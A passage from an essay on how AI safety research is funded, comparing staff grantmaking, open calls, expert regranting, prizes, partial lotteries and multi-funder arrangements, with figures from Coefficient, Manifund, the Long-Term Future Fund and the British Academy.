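The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of staff explained why money was going unspent. He named five organisations, including Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two. He argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and SFF should stop.

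Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can do good work and still have unmet needs. Its next project may fall below Coefficient's bar, or it may want money from other funders to depend less on Coefficient. But some organisations are waiting for Coefficient to have time to review them again, which supports Alexander's point. A funder could give such groups a modest increase automatically and do a full review later.

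Muehlhauser also said that much of the new staff's time would go into active grantmaking, in which a funder identifies a missing project and looks for someone to start it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), he had listed gaps for which funders receive no promising applications, such as tools for verifying international AI treaties.

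In the announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure, its head, Caleb Parikh, argues that a shortage of people who notice important, underrated ideas is a bigger obstacle to spending billions of dollars well than a shortage of evaluation hours. Full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work they fund and rarely develop deep knowledge of any area, so his fund relied mainly on people who did research or ran organisations and made grants part-time.

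### Open calls

In an open call, anyone can apply and a central team chooses. This can find people the funder would never have thought to approach, but it takes a lot of assessment.

| Open call | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, year to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| The Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 8% |

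In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander admits that some good ideas submitted to his grants programme went unfunded because nobody could assess them in enough depth. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI reduced the work by asking only 101 shortlisted applicants for a full proposal. If a full proposal takes 25 to 50 days to write, applicants spent a combined 42 to 84 days per award, compared with at least 330 if all of them had written one.

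The best evidence on what such grants achieve is still the outside evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund's early awards, but the evaluator found very little information about six grants that made up about 36% of the money. Some of those grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so an evaluation based on web searches makes the grants look worse than they were. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do better.

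A later amateur audit, *Review of past grants*, describes a $100,000 grant from 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the grant, the auditor could find no mention of the game online. One failure is unsurprising in a fund that takes risks, but the auditor also complains that the fund rarely reported outcomes. Without such reports, a funder can't learn whether its bar for grants is too high or too low.

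### Regranting

A funder can also give budgets to experts and let them choose the grantees, which is called regranting. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. An expert usually knows a few excellent opportunities that nobody else has noticed, while a professional with $30 million to spend has already funded the obvious ones. The argument is plausible for the first few grants, but each regrantor will eventually run out of good ideas too.

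Manifund's best example of regranting is Timaeus, which received its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its founder at MATS and so knew more about him than an application could show. Richardson writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the money let the group start months earlier. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient.

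Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* values its early grant at $7.6 million, which is 53 times the original sum and more than the entire programme has cost. The multiple comes from crediting Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million and dividing that by the $599,700 it raised in 2023. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the grant's estimated value falls below the programme's cost. The estimate also relies on a later grant as proof of value, but Coefficient could have overestimated the group.

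Richardson, who works for Manifund, also lists three grants that he thinks fitted the programme badly. All three were for at least $100,000 and went to organisations with other funders. In one of them, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave $250,000 to a publication that his own organisation was starting. Hendrycks objected that it was too early to judge. But a donor who wants an expert to find new projects gains little when the expert funds his own organisation's project.

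Evidence from peer review seems to count against giving one person so much discretion. Wang found that papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers drawn at random. But those reviewers were assigned their papers, while regrantors can look for people they already know. Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance.

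### Programmes, prizes and lotteries

A block grant to a training programme requires even less central judgement, because the funder makes one decision and the programme chooses the people. The closest comparison in science is the money governments give universities without a competition. In a study of 17 countries that Schweiger and colleagues cite, those that relied more on competitive grants gained slightly fewer highly cited papers per extra unit of funding. In Japan, competitive grants were associated with greater novelty in senior researchers' work but less in junior researchers' work. Neither study can show cause and effect.

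Prizes let funders judge work after it is done, but they can waste a lot of effort. If a hundred people each spend $5,000 worth of time competing for a $250,000 prize, they use $500,000 worth of time in total. This matters less if the losing entries are useful too. Funders can also reward good grantmakers after seeing how their grants turn out. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, lets selected people make small grants immediately and encourages funders to give bigger budgets to those who do well.

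In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws winners from the rest. The British Academy has awarded its small research grants this way since 2022. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, that around 60% pass the quality threshold, and that more awards go to researchers from ethnic minorities and to universities the Academy had rarely funded.

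Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, compared the Academy's scheme with two fellowships and found that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. Nobody yet knows whether it has led to better research. If the number of awards stays the same, applicants as a group spend more time on applications that fail.

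*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the usual lottery, which gives every application above the threshold the same chance, can fund a clearly weaker proposal over a stronger one. The loss depends on how well reviewers can rank the better applicants. With a σ of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and quality, drawing ten winners from the top half of a hundred applicants produces about half as much as funding the top ten. If the correlation is 0.1, the lottery produces 13% less, and the time it saves could be worth more than that.

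In Wang's data, ranking papers by average score had the largest advantage over a lottery when there were few places. When the extra places equalled 1% of the papers already accepted, the highest-scoring papers ranked 10.7 percentile points higher in citations than a random draw. At 10%, the difference was 6.6 points. A safety funder should therefore avoid lotteries for its few largest grants, but could use one to choose among many similar applications for small grants.

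### More than one funder

A small donor can ignore much of the advice about dividing a budget and give everything to the best opportunity they know. With an α of 0.5, an extra $50,000 for a group that already has $1 million lowers the value of its next dollar by only about 2%. A foundation with $1 billion would quickly exhaust the same opportunity, so it has to spread its money.

Small donors do best where they know something large funders don't, or can pay for something large funders won't. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, from December 2024, mentions researchers outside major institutions, people whose career changes don't suit standard programmes, and ideas that seem too strange to other funders. Some groups can't take Coefficient's money, which one of the regrantors who supported SaferAI, a French organisation, gave as a reason for his grant.

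A donor without such knowledge may do better through a fund. EA Funds warns that people who give alone tend to find the most visible organisations, which often need the money least. The warning is reasonable, though EA Funds benefits if donors agree with it. Habryka recommends that funders on Lightcone Commons allow about 50 hours to choose projects themselves, or about ten to choose evaluators. The platform charges 3%, and evaluators receive another 2% of any money given on their recommendation. For a donor giving $100,000, relying on evaluators would cost an extra $2,000 and save about 40 hours.

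When one funder provides most of a field's money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose a funder wrongly dismisses one promising research direction in five. If it is the only funder, a fifth of the promising directions get no money. If three funders make such mistakes independently, all three reject a given promising direction less than 1% of the time. But having several independent funders also gives harmful projects more chances to get money. If each funder would approve a given harmful project 5% of the time, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three will approve it.

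In 2023 a member of the research organisation FAR.AI called the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy unhealthy, although they thought the foundation handled its power well. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Muehlhauser still describes money from other funders as scarcer than Coefficient's, so smaller groups may find it harder to get several funders.

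Having several funders gives little protection against bad grant decisions if they all rely on the same advisers, but even a single donor can pay for several independent judgements. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, where he could rely on evaluators from outside Coefficient. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. But the field is small, and one reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

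Lightcone Commons also tries to keep two funders from each waiting for the other to pay. It uses a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which evaluators and funders state how much they would give each project before another becomes a better use of the money. Funders who want the same project then share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $9 million would support a project until it has $100,000, and a funder with $1 million would support it until it has $150,000. They pay $90,000 and $10,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.
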